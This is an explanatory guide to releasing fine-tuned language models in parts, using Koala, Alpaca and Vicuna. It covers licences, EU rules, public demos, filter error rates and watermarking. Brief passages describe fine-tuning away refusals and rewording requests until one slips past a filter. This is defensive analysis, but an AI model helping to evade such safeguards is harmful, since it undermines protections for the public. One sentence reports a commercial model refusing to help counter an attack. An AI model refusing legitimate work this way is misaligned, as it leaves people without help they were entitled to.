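# Releasing a language model in parts: demo, training framework, evaluation queries and weight differences

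## What a language model release consists of

A language model is a program that takes a piece of text and repeatedly predicts the next word or part of a word until it has produced an answer. Its predictions depend on its architecture, which is the fixed layout of its calculations, and its weights, which are learned numbers, usually billions of them. During training, a computer works through a large body of text and adjusts the weights as it goes, so that they "capture what the model has learned" (*Beyond the Binary*, 2026). Anyone with a copy of the weights, a program that carries out the calculations and a large enough computer can run the model without asking its makers.

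Training a leading model from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Most teams therefore start with an existing model, called the base model, and train it further on a smaller, chosen set of data, a process called fine-tuning. Fine-tuning can be very cheap, and it can turn a base model that only continues text into one that answers questions and holds a conversation. A fine-tuned model usually keeps the architecture of its base model, with every weight in the same place and only the values changed.

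A team with a fine-tuned model can release several things, each with or without the others. It can offer a demo, which is a web page where people talk to the model while it stays on the team's own server. It can also publish the code, the training data, the questions it used to evaluate the model, or the weights.

### Hosted-only, open-weight and open-source models

The public can only send text to a hosted-only model and get text back. Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026), in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, stress that many things can come between the input and the output, including filters, hidden instructions placed before the user's message, web search and sometimes more than one model. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, whether or not the data and training code are public. Michaelov and colleagues also ask for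 a full account of the architecture, the tokenizer (the component that cuts text into the units the model reads) and enough code to run the model on any input.

"Open source" is a stronger claim than "open-weight". *Openness in AI and downstream governance* (Foster, 2025) quotes the Open Source Initiative's definition, which requires the freedom to use a system for any purpose without asking permission, study how it works, modify it and share it. Many models that companies advertise as open source do not meet this definition. Meta attaches restrictive licence conditions to its Llama models and publishes the code for running them but not for training them, so the *International AI Safety Report 2026* classes them as open-weight. Critics call the looser use of "open source" "open washing".

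Users disagree about how complete a release needs to be. *Open AI in the Wild* (Lee, Howison and colleagues, 2026) studied r/LocalLLaMA, a forum for people who run models on their own machines. Some members would call a model "open source" only if it came with the code and data needed to rebuild it from scratch, while others valued any release they could use. For judging a particular release, a list of its parts is more informative than the label.

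### LLaMA and the first models built on it

On 24 February 2023, Meta announced LLaMA, a family of base models. According to Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023), the models came in four sizes, from 7 billion to 65 billion parameters (here synonymous with weights). Meta said it would grant access case by case to researchers in universities, government, civil society and industry, under a noncommercial licence.

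The restriction on access lasted about a week. On 3 March someone posted a torrent on the forum 4chan that let users download the model from one another's computers, according to Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online*. A Meta spokesperson quoted in Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* did not deny the leak and defended the policy of sharing models with researchers. Meta also asked GitHub, the code-hosting site, to remove one user's copy, which went offline, but other copies stayed in circulation. In June, US senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Mark Zuckerberg that the full model was now available "to anyone, anywhere in the world, without monitoring or oversight" (Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, & the Law, 2023).

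University groups were already fine-tuning LLaMA. At Stanford, Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues built Alpaca. They had OpenAI's hosted model text-davinci-003 write 52,000 example instructions with answers, for under $500, then trained the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on them for three hours on eight graphics processors, for under $100. In a small blind test by Alpaca's five student authors, who acknowledged the test's limits, Alpaca won 90 comparisons and text-davinci-003 won 89. The team published its data and training recipe and opened a demo, but held back the weights while it asked Meta for guidance.

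Outsiders could retrain Alpaca but not download it. The Vicuna Team (2023), a group from Berkeley and four other universities, made nearly the opposite choice on 30 March. It fine-tuned the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA on about 70,000 conversations that ChatGPT users had posted on the website ShareGPT, at a training cost of around $300. It released a demo, code and weights but had no plan to release the conversations, so outsiders could download the model without being able to retrain it on the same data.

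### What the Koala team published

Berkeley Artificial Intelligence Research (BAIR), a university laboratory, released Koala in April 2023. It was also a fine-tuned version of LLaMA, trained on dialogue data from the web, much of it conversations with models such as ChatGPT. The release had five parts.

The most visible was an online demo, on a site belonging to LMSYS, the group behind Vicuna. A visitor needed only a browser.

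Koala's training framework, EasyLM, contains code for pre-training, fine-tuning, evaluating and serving language models. EasyLM is older than Koala. Its repository dates from November 2022, according to Ecosyste.ms' *awesome-llama*, and its last code change was in August 2024. It is a general tool, so people can train other models with it without using Koala.

The team put its data preprocessing code, which turns raw conversations into training examples, in a separate repository. The announcement describes the datasets, but the team released only some of them, according to the European Open Source AI Index's *Koala* entry, a part-by-part audit. Outsiders can therefore read how the team prepared its data but can't fully repeat the preparation.

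The fourth item was the test set, the fixed list of queries the team used to judge Koala's answers. A copy named *Koala-test-set* is on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models and datasets, and has fewer than a thousand entries. The queries look like things people really type. One pastes in a photo editor's rambling business history and asks for a professional rewrite that will "tell a touching story". Others have since used the set on unrelated models. For example, a Stanford NLP directory holds the results of a run on GPT-4, with files from February 2024.

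The weights came last, as a weight diff, which is a file holding the fine-tuned weights minus the base weights. The team explained in its documentation, reposted in Hugging Face's *Koala 7b*, that LLaMA's licence kept it from releasing the full weights. A user had to obtain LLaMA separately, convert it to EasyLM's format and run a script that combined it with the diff. The diff is as large as the model. The listing by young-geng in *koala* shows 26 gigabytes for each 13-billion-parameter version, the size of 13 billion numbers at two bytes each.

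Some parts of the release are now harder to find than others. The European Open Source AI Index followed one link to the weight differences and found an empty folder, though the Hugging Face repository lists the files. Checking more than one address can therefore help establish whether part of an old release was ever published.

| Part | What a user can do with it | What an outsider can check | Can the releaser withdraw it? | What misuse it could serve |
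|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online demo | Talk to the model in a browser | How the whole hosted system answers on that day | Yes, by switching off the server | Spam, fraud or disinformation, within the host's filters and limits; collecting answers to train an imitation |
| Training framework (EasyLM) | Train, run and evaluate other models | Whether the code matches the described method | Only the original copy | Training a model that has no safeguards |
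| Data preprocessing code | Prepare similar conversation data | How the team selected and formatted its examples, but not the missing data | Only the original copy | Preparing data for a harmful fine-tune |
| Test set of queries | Put the same questions to any model | Whether the questions are fair and the reported comparison holds up | Only the original copy | Little direct harm; a developer could train on the questions to inflate a score |
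| Weight diff, with the LLaMA weights | Rebuild Koala, run it privately, fine-tune it further | Behaviour of a fixed version, the probabilities behind each answer, internal workings | No, once others have downloaded it | Anything the model is capable of, with no outside filter or log |

The difference between having a demo and having the weights matters most to people testing the model. A host can change a demo at any time, and testers may never know. Michaelov and colleagues cite a test of whether models can recognise prime numbers, on which scores differed by as much as 60% between the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Neither of those GPT-3.5 versions is still available, so nobody can rerun the test on them. Even with a stable demo, a tester cannot tell whether a refusal came from the model or from a filter around it. A demo can show that a model is able to do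 something at least once, but measuring how often it does so, or comparing it reliably with another model, requires weights that stay fixed. Explaining the behaviour may also require the training data and code.

### Release as a gradient

It is tempting to sort all this into open and closed. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, replaced the two boxes with six levels:

- fully closed, where nobody outside the developer can use the system
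- gradual or staged release, which widens access in steps
- hosted access through a simple interface, such as a demo
- access through an API, a connection that lets other people's software send requests to the model
- downloadable, where users get the weights but the developer withholds some other parts
- fully open, with every part public

The more open a release is, the more easily outsiders can audit and study the system, and the less control the developer has over the risks. Solaiman treats gating, or checking who gets access, as a separate choice that a developer can combine with hosting, an API or a download. Gating works best when the developer keeps the model on its own machines. Solaiman calls it unreliable for downloads, since an approved user can pass the files on, though it still provides some barrier.

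The scale describes whole systems, but the parts of a release like Koala's fall at different points on it. The demo was hosted access, the code was fully open, the weight diff was downloadable, and some of the data stayed closed. Solaiman's paper also sorts the parts by purpose, which fits Koala better. Some parts give access to the model, some help others analyse its risks (training data, evaluation results), and some help others replicate it (training code, settings). For each part, a releaser can ask which purpose it serves and whether a less risky part would serve that purpose as well.

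Formal openness is also a poor predictor of how many people will use a part of a release. *Beyond Release* (2025) distinguishes making a part available from giving people real access, which also depends on resources and ease of use. Koala's weight diff was open to anyone, but using it required the LLaMA weights, suitable hardware and the ability to run command-line scripts. The demo was less open but far easier to use, so it was probably more useful to someone with no technical skill who wanted a convincing scam letter.

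### What a releaser can take back

A developer can generally move back along the release gradient if it has gone no further than API access. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a developer who hosts a model can monitor use, limit the rate of requests, revoke access, update safeguards, investigate abuse and shut the model down. The Alpaca team shut down its demo, citing hosting costs and "the inadequacies of our content filters". But shutting down a hosted model does not erase the text it has already produced, such as the answers from another developer's model that made up Alpaca's training data.

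A developer cannot recall weights that someone has already downloaded. Hugging Face or GitHub can delete a repository, which the *International AI Safety Report* counts as a significant barrier to casual misusers, but anyone determined can look for a copy that others have stored or reposted. A user can also fine-tune away a model's refusals and share the result, so one person's work can put a model without safeguards in many hands. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) singles out this danger. Fixes spread less reliably, because the developer can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone install it.

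A weight diff only delays this loss of control. Another user merged Koala's diff with LLaMA and posted the complete model on Hugging Face as *koala 13B HF*. After that, deleting the original diff would have changed little. A plan to release a model gradually also doesn't help if the weights leak early. Solaiman gives the example of the image generator Stable Diffusion, whose makers offered hosted access in 2022 and planned to release the weights later. The weights leaked 12 days after the hosted release.

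Permanence is also a large part of why weights are worth publishing. A researcher who has stored a copy can repeat an experiment years later, whatever the developer has done since, and a user can keep working when a hosted service changes its rules or declines a request. In July 2026, Hugging Face used GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, to respond to an attack after a commercial frontier model refused to help, according to SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026).

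## Checking what the licences and data terms allow

A team that fine-tunes a model starts with a base model that someone else trained, and other people or other models wrote much of the data it uses. The team can't take back weights once it has published them, so it needs to check what the licences and data terms allow before it releases anything.

The team can start with a simple list that records, for each ingredient, who controls it, which document sets the terms (a licence, a website's terms of use, a privacy policy) and whether those terms restrict use, redistribution or both. The team then works out which ingredients went into each part of the release. General training code doesn't inherit the base model's licence, but the fine-tuned weights may be subject to the terms of almost every ingredient on the list.

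### Koala's and Alpaca's upstream terms

The Koala team's licence notice restricts Koala's weights to academic research, subject to LLaMA's licence, OpenAI's terms of use and the "Privacy Practices of ShareGPT". The team released its training and inference code under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that lets anyone use, change and sell the code if they keep the required notices.

The three sets of terms work differently. LLaMA's licence let researchers use Meta's model for noncommercial purposes. OpenAI's terms were a contract with its customers, and the March 2023 version barred them from using output "to develop models that compete with OpenAI" (quoted in Henderson and Lemley, 2024, *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*). A privacy policy tells users what a service does with their data, but it does not by itself give outsiders permission to train on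 that data. Chats posted on ShareGPT may also contain details about other people, so data protection law can be an obstacle to publishing them even when no licence restricts it.

Taori and colleagues gave three reasons for prohibiting commercial use of Alpaca: LLaMA's noncommercial licence, OpenAI's ban on competing models, and their own lack of adequate safety measures. They still treated each part of the release differently.

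| Part | Upstream terms that mattered most | What the team did |
|---|---|---|
| Koala code | None of the three | Released it under Apache 2.0 |
| Koala weights | LLaMA's licence, OpenAI's terms, ShareGPT's privacy practices | Released a weight diff for academic research only |
| Alpaca data (52,000 instructions and answers) | OpenAI's terms | Released it for research use |
| Alpaca demo | LLaMA's licence, OpenAI's terms | Opened it for noncommercial uses that followed LLaMA's licence |
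| Alpaca weights | LLaMA's licence, OpenAI's terms | Held them back and asked Meta for guidance |

Both teams used a research-only condition to deal with OpenAI's terms as well as Meta's. The condition fits Meta's terms better, because OpenAI's clause concerned competition, and a free academic chatbot can compete with a paid one. The condition probably made a dispute with OpenAI less likely, but it didn't clearly satisfy the clause.

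### The argument for publishing a diff

The Koala and Vicuna teams both took LLaMA's licence to rule out publishing their full fine-tuned weights. FastChat, the Vicuna team's code repository, explains that the first Vicuna weights were deltas "to comply with the LLaMA model license". The reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. The licence forbids the team to pass on LLaMA's weights.
2. The diff doesn't contain LLaMA's weights, and nobody can run it alone.
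3. Anyone who rebuilds the fine-tuned model must already have LLaMA, on whatever terms Meta set.
4. The team has therefore passed on only its own contribution.

The arithmetic is sound, since nobody can recover either model from the weight difference alone. The third step was already weak when the teams relied on it, because LLaMA had leaked and a user could combine the difference with a torrented copy without dealing with Meta.

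Releasing a diff also doesn't address the other two sets of terms, because subtracting LLaMA's weights leaves the changes that came from training on ChatGPT's answers and ShareGPT users' conversations. If OpenAI or one of those users had a valid objection to the full model, it would probably apply to the diff too.

Whether the teams needed a diff at all depends on some unsettled questions of copyright and contract.

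### Whether copyright protects weights

A copyright licence permits something that copyright would otherwise forbid. If copyright doesn't cover weights, Meta's licence had a much weaker legal basis.

Henderson, a computer scientist, and Lemley, a law professor, think US copyright probably doesn't cover model weights, partly because it requires a human author. The US Copyright Office treats a person who only writes a prompt for an image generator like someone giving instructions to a commissioned artist, with the machine deciding how to carry them out. Henderson and Lemley see training in much the same way, because people choose the data and the method but an automated process sets billions of individual values. US copyright also excludes methods of operation, and weights are arguably a method for turning inputs into outputs.

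Copyright protects compiled software even though no programmer typed its ones and zeros. Henderson and Lemley distinguish weights from compiled software because a compiler translates code that a human wrote, while weights have no human-written original. They also doubt that a company could protect weights as a compilation of its training data, since companies generally don't own that data. Arguing that the weights contain the data would also help the writers who are suing AI companies for copying their work.

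The code that runs a model is easier to protect than the weights, but protecting it gives the developer little control over the weights, because users can usually load them with someone else's program.

*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that there is still no settled precedent. It leans against protection, but cites Henderson and Lemley for the point, so it is hardly an independent second opinion. The answer may differ in Europe. *Training Foundation Models as Data Compression* (2024) argues that the sui generis right, which protects investment in databases there, can also protect investment in a model.

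### Whether a diff is a derivative work

A derivative work is based on an earlier one, as a translation is based on a novel, and its maker normally needs permission from the owner of the original. *Training Foundation Models as Data Compression* describes a fine-tuned model as a derivative work of both the base model and the tuning data. On that view, the full Koala weights are a derivative work of both LLaMA and the conversations used to train Koala.

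The diff is a harder case. According to Henderson and Lemley, a derivative work in US law must be "substantially similar" to a particular original. A diff looks nothing like LLaMA, because the subtraction removed most of what the two models had in common. But its main purpose is to recreate a model very much like LLaMA, and the Koala team published the script for doing so. A court might side with the team if it compared only the files, but might not if it considered their purpose.

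Existing licences don't help much here. Chae and colleagues point out that terms such as "modification" and "linking" have fairly clear meanings for software, but a model's possible derivatives range from fine-tuned versions to outputs and other models trained on those outputs. If LLaMA's weights aren't protected by copyright, neither Koala's full weights nor the diff can be an infringing derivative of them.

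### Whom the terms bind

Meta could also rely on contract law, which doesn't require it to own a copyright. But a contract generally binds only people who agreed to it, so researchers who applied to Meta and accepted its conditions were more exposed to a contract claim than someone who downloaded the leaked copy without agreeing to them.

Companies have since made it easier to prove that users agreed to their terms. By the time Henderson and Lemley wrote, anyone downloading Llama from an official repository had to click to accept its terms. But people still re-upload models with the terms changed or missing. Most US courts expect a website to give users reasonable notice of its terms. In January 2024 a court rejected Meta's contract claim against Bright Data, a company that had collected public Facebook and Instagram data without logging in.

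The same distinction matters for OpenAI's terms. The Alpaca team dealt with OpenAI directly, generating its data through OpenAI's service, while Vicuna's data came from conversations that other people had posted. Henderson and Lemley argue that if a user posts an answer online, a third party who never agreed to the terms can train on it. Vicuna's position was therefore probably stronger than Alpaca's, at least if its developers weren't bound by OpenAI accounts of their own. Koala's web conversations raise the same issue.

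Even someone who did agree might have a defence, because US copyright law can override a contract claim that does little more than recreate copyright. Courts disagree about how far this doctrine, called preemption, extends. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, enforced a software contract, reasoning that an agreement between two parties is different from a copyright. Many courts have followed it, but Henderson and Lemley see a growing risk of preemption in the Second, Sixth and perhaps Ninth Circuits. They consider bans on competition even less secure than rules about responsible use, because such bans can also conflict with antitrust law.

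Ignoring the terms would still be unwise. Henderson and Lemley wrote mainly about US law, and in 2024 they knew of no model developer that had gone to court to enforce its responsible-use terms, so their predictions were largely untested. A company can also close a user's account or refuse access to its next model without going to court.

### Meta's takedown notices

Meta was asserting copyright in LLaMA while these teams were making their decisions. On 20 March 2023, two weeks before Koala came out, an agent for Meta sent GitHub a copyright takedown notice for a repository called llama-dl. The agent described Meta as "the copyright owner and/or the owner of exclusive rights" in LLaMA and alleged that all or most of the copies other users had made of the repository were also infringing. GitHub applied the notice to all 403 repositories in the network.

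The notice makes the university teams' caution easier to understand, but it is weak evidence that Meta was right about the law, because a website can act on a takedown notice without a court deciding who owns the material. Henderson and Lemley report that Meta eventually gave up as LLaMA spread and people began to contest its requests.

Meta later took action over modified models too, sending the Heretic Free Software Project a legal notice about Llama derivatives in May 2026, according to AI-Radar's *Meta's Legal Notice and Heretic's Response*. The project removed the derivatives from the repositories it controlled. A small team may well comply with such a letter even if the claim behind it would fail in court.

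### Licences that allow redistribution

The Vicuna team stopped releasing weight differences before the licence changed. FastChat lists version 1.3, from 22 June 2023, as complete merged weights, although its base was still the original LLaMA.

Meta released Llama 2 on 18 July under a licence that let people redistribute the original and modified weights, but they had to include the licence. Users had to follow Meta's use policy, and companies whose products had more than 700 million monthly users at the time of release needed separate permission. Two weeks later the Vicuna team released version 1.5, which was based on Llama 2, so the team no longer had a licensing reason to publish a diff.

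Llama 2's licence prohibited using the model or its outputs to improve any large language model other than Llama 2 and its derivatives. A team could therefore publish a fine-tuned Llama 2 but couldn't use its answers to train a model from another family. Meta lifted this restriction for Llama 3.1 in July 2024 and instead required the names of derived models to begin with "Llama".

Standard open-source licences are now common. Chae and colleagues examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026 and found 223 under Apache 2.0 and 63 under MIT, a short licence that requires little more than keeping the copyright notice. Another 75 had no explicit licence, so anyone fine-tuning them has no clear permission to rely on. Brand and Lambert (2026) report in *Latest open artifacts (#24)* that Google and Meta have switched to Apache 2.0.

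A team that starts from an MIT or Apache 2.0 model can normally publish its full fine-tuned weights. It should still check where that model came from, because other licences may also apply. For example, DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained some smaller models on a larger model's outputs, and these distilled models are subject to both the MIT licence and the licences of their own base models. A permissive licence for the weights also does not settle the rights in the training data.

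Adding restrictions to a permissive licence is also difficult. Chae and colleagues argue that Apache 2.0 gives such broad rights that a separate use policy conflicts with it and may have no force. *From Open Text Models to Open Multimodal Reasoners* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Swiss team behind Apertus 1.5 uses both, releasing weights under Apache 2.0 through a gated download that records the user's agreement to a use policy. The gate gives the team better evidence of agreement than a link at the bottom of a page, but it doesn't remove the conflict Chae and colleagues describe.

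Apertus took a different approach to data from Koala. Its developers used only openly available data, excluded material under restrictive licences and applied websites' opt-outs even to text collected earlier. This was a lot of work, but the team did it before training, when it could still leave out a problematic source.

### The hosting clause in GLM-5.3's licence

Some developers of large open-weight models now use custom licences aimed at big companies. Willison (2026) quotes several of these clauses in *7 posts tagged "janky-licenses"*. The conditions in these clauses and the one for Z.ai's GLM-5.3 vary considerably.

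| Model and release date | Who the clause affects | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2, July 2025 | Commercial products with over 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue | Display "Kimi K2" prominently |
| Devstral 2, December 2025 | Companies with over $20 million in monthly revenue | The licence gives them no rights |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | Hosting businesses in groups with over $20 million in revenue over 12 months | Sign a separate agreement before commercial use |
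| GLM-5.3, August 2026 | Hosting businesses in groups with over $10 billion in revenue over 12 months | Pass a security review before commercial use |

Most of GLM-5.3's licence follows MIT closely, letting people use, change, fine-tune, redistribute and sell the model. An extra clause, which Brand and Lambert reproduce, applies to a licensee if it or an affiliate operates a "Model as a Service" business and their combined revenue exceeds $10 billion over any 12 consecutive months. Such a licensee must pass a security review by Z.ai before using the model, or anything derived from it, commercially. Z.ai decides the review's scope and method, though the licence requires it to do so reasonably.

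The threshold counts the revenue of the whole group, so a very large company can't avoid the review by keeping its hosting business small. According to noze's *GLM-5.3*, a hosting business gives third parties access to inference (running the model) or fine-tuning, with meaningful control over inputs, parameters or training data. The definition excludes products that build the model into specific features, and services that only relay requests to a model hosted by someone else. Microsoft's catalogue entry *FW GLM 5.3* offers the model through Fireworks, a separate company. Whether the relaying exclusion covers this arrangement would depend on who hosts the model and what control customers get.

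Brand and Lambert also point out that the English text doesn't define "affiliates", whereas Chinese law defines the term used in the Chinese text. A large company might therefore need legal advice to find out whether it has crossed the threshold.

The clause changes very little for a university group, which can fine-tune GLM-5.3 and publish the full weights without a review. But the clause also covers derivative works, so a cloud company above the threshold may need to pass the review before selling access to the group's version. The group should state this clearly and not label its release plain MIT. To avoid the issue, it could use the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash, which is under MIT according to KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026).

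The clause is also a limited safeguard against misuse. It gives Z.ai some influence over the largest hosts, but someone running the model privately never has to go through the review.

### When EU law treats a fine-tuner as a provider

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on the provider of a general-purpose AI model, whatever the model's licence allows. A provider must keep technical documentation, give information to developers who build on the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. A team that modifies another developer's model can become a provider itself.

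Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a modifier becomes a provider if the modification uses more than one third of the compute, the number of arithmetic operations in training, that went into the original model. If the modifier can't find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold is one third of 10²³ operations, or one third of 10²⁵ for a model with systemic risk, the Act's category for the most capable models. The new provider's duties cover only the modification, so its training summary would describe the data it added. The Commission can revise the threshold, so a team should check the version in force when it releases its model.

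Vicuna 1.5 shows how far an ordinary fine-tune falls below this line. FastChat gives its training data as 370 million tokens, the pieces of text a model reads. A common estimate of compute is six operations per weight per token. For the 13-billion-parameter version:

- Training the base model, Llama 2, on about 2 trillion tokens took 6 × 13 billion × 2 trillion, or about 1.6 × 10²³ operations.
- One third of that is about 5.2 × 10²² operations.
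- One pass over Vicuna's data took 6 × 13 billion × 370 million, or about 2.9 × 10¹⁹ operations.

The fine-tune used about 0.02% of the base model's compute, some 1,800 times less than the threshold. Training on the same data several times would still leave it far below the threshold. A team would need to train this model on roughly 670 billion tokens to become a provider.

A much larger modification could come close to one third. Xu and colleagues started with an 8-billion-parameter version of Apertus that had seen 15 trillion tokens and trained it on about 4 trillion more, or 27% of the original amount. They were updating their own project's model, so the rule for outside modifiers wasn't relevant. An outside team doing the same would have been just below one third, and would have had to add the compute from its later training stages.

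A team that does cross the threshold has fewer duties if it publishes the weights under a free and open-source licence and the model doesn't have systemic risk. It still needs the copyright policy and the training summary. The guidelines don't accept research-only or noncommercial licences for this purpose, so Koala's terms wouldn't qualify. GLM-5.3's review clause would probably be a problem too.

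A team below the threshold can still have duties under the AI Act. If it opens a public demo, it may become the provider of an AI system, which is a separate legal category. One of a provider's duties is to make sure visitors know they are talking to a machine, unless that is already obvious.

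## Running a public demo

Before opening a demo, a team has to decide which version of the model to host, what to filter, whether to watermark the answers, what visitors must agree to, what to log, who will read complaints and when to shut the demo down. A demo also costs the team money every day it stays open, unlike a file on Hugging Face.

### What a demo is for

The Alpaca and Koala teams both hoped that visitors to their demos would find problems the teams had missed. Taori and colleagues wrote that interaction "can expose unexpected capabilities and failures" and would guide their later evaluations. They had already found Alpaca naming Dar es Salaam as the capital of Tanzania, which it stopped being in 1974, but a small team can try only a limited number of questions. Geng, Gudibande and colleagues (2023), in *Koala*, gave much the same reason and asked researchers to report anything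 alarming.

A demo also lets people judge a model without relying on the developer's tests. A nurse or teacher who doesn't code can ask about their own work and may notice mistakes that a programmer wouldn't.

The third use is collecting conversations. The Vicuna team opened its demo in March 2023 with scores from GPT-4 acting as judge. In Arena's copy of a later post, the team said this method couldn't produce scalable ratings that included new models as they arrived. It therefore built a site where visitors chat with two unnamed models side by side and vote for the better one. Zheng, Sheng and colleagues (2023) published the first ranking in *Chatbot Arena* on 3 May. By 8 May, the site had collected about 13,000 votes, according to LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Updates (Week 2)* (2023), and Vicuna and Koala ranked fourth and fifth of 13 models, behind three commercial ones.

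LMSYS released 33,000 of these conversations, with the votes, in July, and a much larger set called LMSYS-Chat-1M in September. This let researchers study what people ask chatbots, which until then mostly only the companies running them could see. But the visitors had chosen to spend time comparing chatbots, so their questions may not be typical.

### Which version to host

A team should host the same version that it plans to publish, or say clearly that the demo differs. A version includes more than the weights, because the same weights can behave differently with a different system prompt (hidden instructions placed before the conversation), settings for how randomly the model picks words, or chat template (the file that arranges a conversation in the format the model learned in training). A good record covers all of these, along with the date of each change.

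Meta's launch of Llama 4 in April 2025 went wrong at this step because the model people voted on was not the one Meta released, though the two had nearly the same name. Meta published the weights of two models, Scout and Maverick, and a version of Maverick quickly took second place on Chatbot Arena, by then called LMArena, with a score of 1417. In its launch post, which Willison quotes, Meta credited the score to "an experimental chat version". Meta described that version in its documentation as "optimized for conversationality", according to The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (2025).

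LMArena responded by publishing more than 2,000 of the head-to-head comparisons and adding the downloadable Maverick to the site, according to a statement quoted by Willison (2025). The experimental version wrote longer answers, with more formatting and frequent emoticons, and fell from second to fifth when LMArena adjusted for style. The downloadable version ranked 32nd on 12 April, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). The Decoder adds that the gaps between models were often marginal, so 32nd place sounds worse than it was. Still, anyone who chose Maverick because it ranked second got a model that voters liked less.

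Ashley Gabriel, a Meta spokesperson, replied that "we experiment with all types of custom variants" and that this one "also performs well on LMArena". Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, denied a separate rumour that Meta had trained on test questions, and blamed the uneven quality users were seeing on services that hadn't yet set the model up properly. Neither reply addresses the main complaint. The ranking could mislead people even if Meta hadn't trained on test questions, and the experimental version was a different model, not a better-configured copy of the public one. Meta's best defence is that it disclosed the difference, though only in a few words. Willison had missed the disclosure, and told The Verge that the score was "completely worthless to me" because the model that earned it wasn't available.

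Meta may have explicitly broken LMArena's rules, although The Verge judged that it hadn't. The policy that LMSYS (2024) had published limited the leaderboard to models with open weights, a public API or a public service, and Meta's experimental version doesn't seem to have had any of these.

The site, now called Arena, has since tightened its rules. Under its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, last updated in April 2026, a developer who wants a ranking before release must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will publish. The public must be able to use the model within two weeks of the score. If the two versions differ, Arena removes the score until it has tested the public one.

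Developers may still test several unreleased variants anonymously, and LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* defends this on the grounds that every developer can do so, capacity permitting. If a developer tests ten variants and releases the one voters liked best, its score is probably partly due to luck. LMArena partly corrects for this by treating the score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive after the release. LMArena also lets developers choose a system prompt, so someone who downloads the weights may need the same prompt to get the behaviour voters saw.

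### Filtering messages and answers

A filter can check the visitor's message, the model's answer or both. Checking the message saves compute, because the host can reject a request before running the model, but it misses harmless questions that get harmful answers. Checking the answer solves that problem but adds a delay, since the filter needs at least part of the answer before the visitor sees it.

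The Alpaca and Koala demos both used OpenAI's moderation service, which flags text that breaks OpenAI's usage policies. Vicuna's did too, according to The Decoder. The three university groups did not have to build their own filters, but they had to send text from their demos to OpenAI and accept its definition of harm.

Even a filter with good error rates makes many mistakes on a busy site. Suppose a demo receives 100,000 messages a day and 1% of them are harmful. The filter catches 95% of the harmful messages and wrongly blocks 2% of the rest.

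| | Messages a day | Blocked | Let through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 1,000 | 950 | 50 |
| Harmless | 99,000 | 1,980 | 97,020 |

The filter blocks 2,930 messages, and about two thirds of them are harmless. Harmless messages are so much more common that a small error rate on them produces more blocks than a high success rate on the harmful ones. If only 0.1% of messages were harmful, more than 95% of the blocked messages would be harmless.

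If the team made the filter stricter, so that it caught 99% of harmful messages but wrongly blocked 5% of the others, 10 harmful messages would get through instead of 50, and the number of harmless messages blocked would rise to 4,950. Which setting is better depends on how much harm the 50 messages could cause. The stricter setting is worth the extra wrong refusals if the model would otherwise produce fifty working pieces of malware a day, but not if it would produce fifty rude poems.

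These rates are also per message, and a visitor who wants a harmful answer can keep rewording the request. If each attempt has a 5% chance of getting past the filter, 14 independent attempts give about a 51% chance that at least one will succeed. Real attempts aren't independent, and someone who learns from each refusal may well do better. The team should limit how many requests one visitor can send and watch for people whose messages the filter keeps blocking.

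At 30 seconds each, reading all 2,930 messages the filter blocks in a day would take about 24 hours of work, or three people working full time. The 50 that got through are harder to find, because a random sample of 200 allowed messages would have about a 90% chance of containing none of them. Reviewers will find more by reading the messages that visitors report and those that the filter came close to blocking.

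### Watermarking the answers

The Alpaca team also watermarked everything its demo produced, so that other people could detect "with some probability" whether a text came from Alpaca. It used a method that Kirchenbauer and colleagues published in 2023. Before the model picks each token, the program uses the previous token to split the vocabulary into two lists in a way that looks random, and makes the tokens on one list slightly more likely. Anyone who knows the rule can recreate the lists without the model and count how many of a text's tokens came from the favoured one.

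If the lists are equally long, ordinary text of 200 tokens should contain about 100 favoured tokens, give or take about 7. A text with 140 is almost certainly watermarked, because a count that high would occur by chance less than once in ten million texts. A 20-token message with 14 favoured tokens has the same proportion, but the evidence is weak because chance would produce at least that many about 6% of the time. A watermark is therefore better for identifying a fake news article than a one-line scam message, and thorough rewording can remove it from either.

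A watermark can help establish where a text came from, but it doesn't stop anyone from misusing the demo. The host's program adds the watermark while the model is running, so someone who has the weights can leave that step out.

### Terms, logging and consent

The Koala team applied its research-only terms to the demo too and asked people to report violations. Such terms can't stop an anonymous visitor from misusing the demo, but honest visitors can learn from them what the demo is for, and the host has clear grounds for blocking anyone who breaks them.

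OpenRouter's *Stealth Program End User License Agreement* is a more detailed example. OpenRouter is a service that passes users' requests to models that other companies run, and the agreement covers models whose developers want to stay anonymous during a preview. Users may not bypass safety measures, create malware or submit certain sensitive data, such as health information. They also may not publicise "confidential technical information regarding the performance" of the models. A research team shouldn't copy that last clause, because it could discourage visitors from publishing the failures the demo is meant to find.

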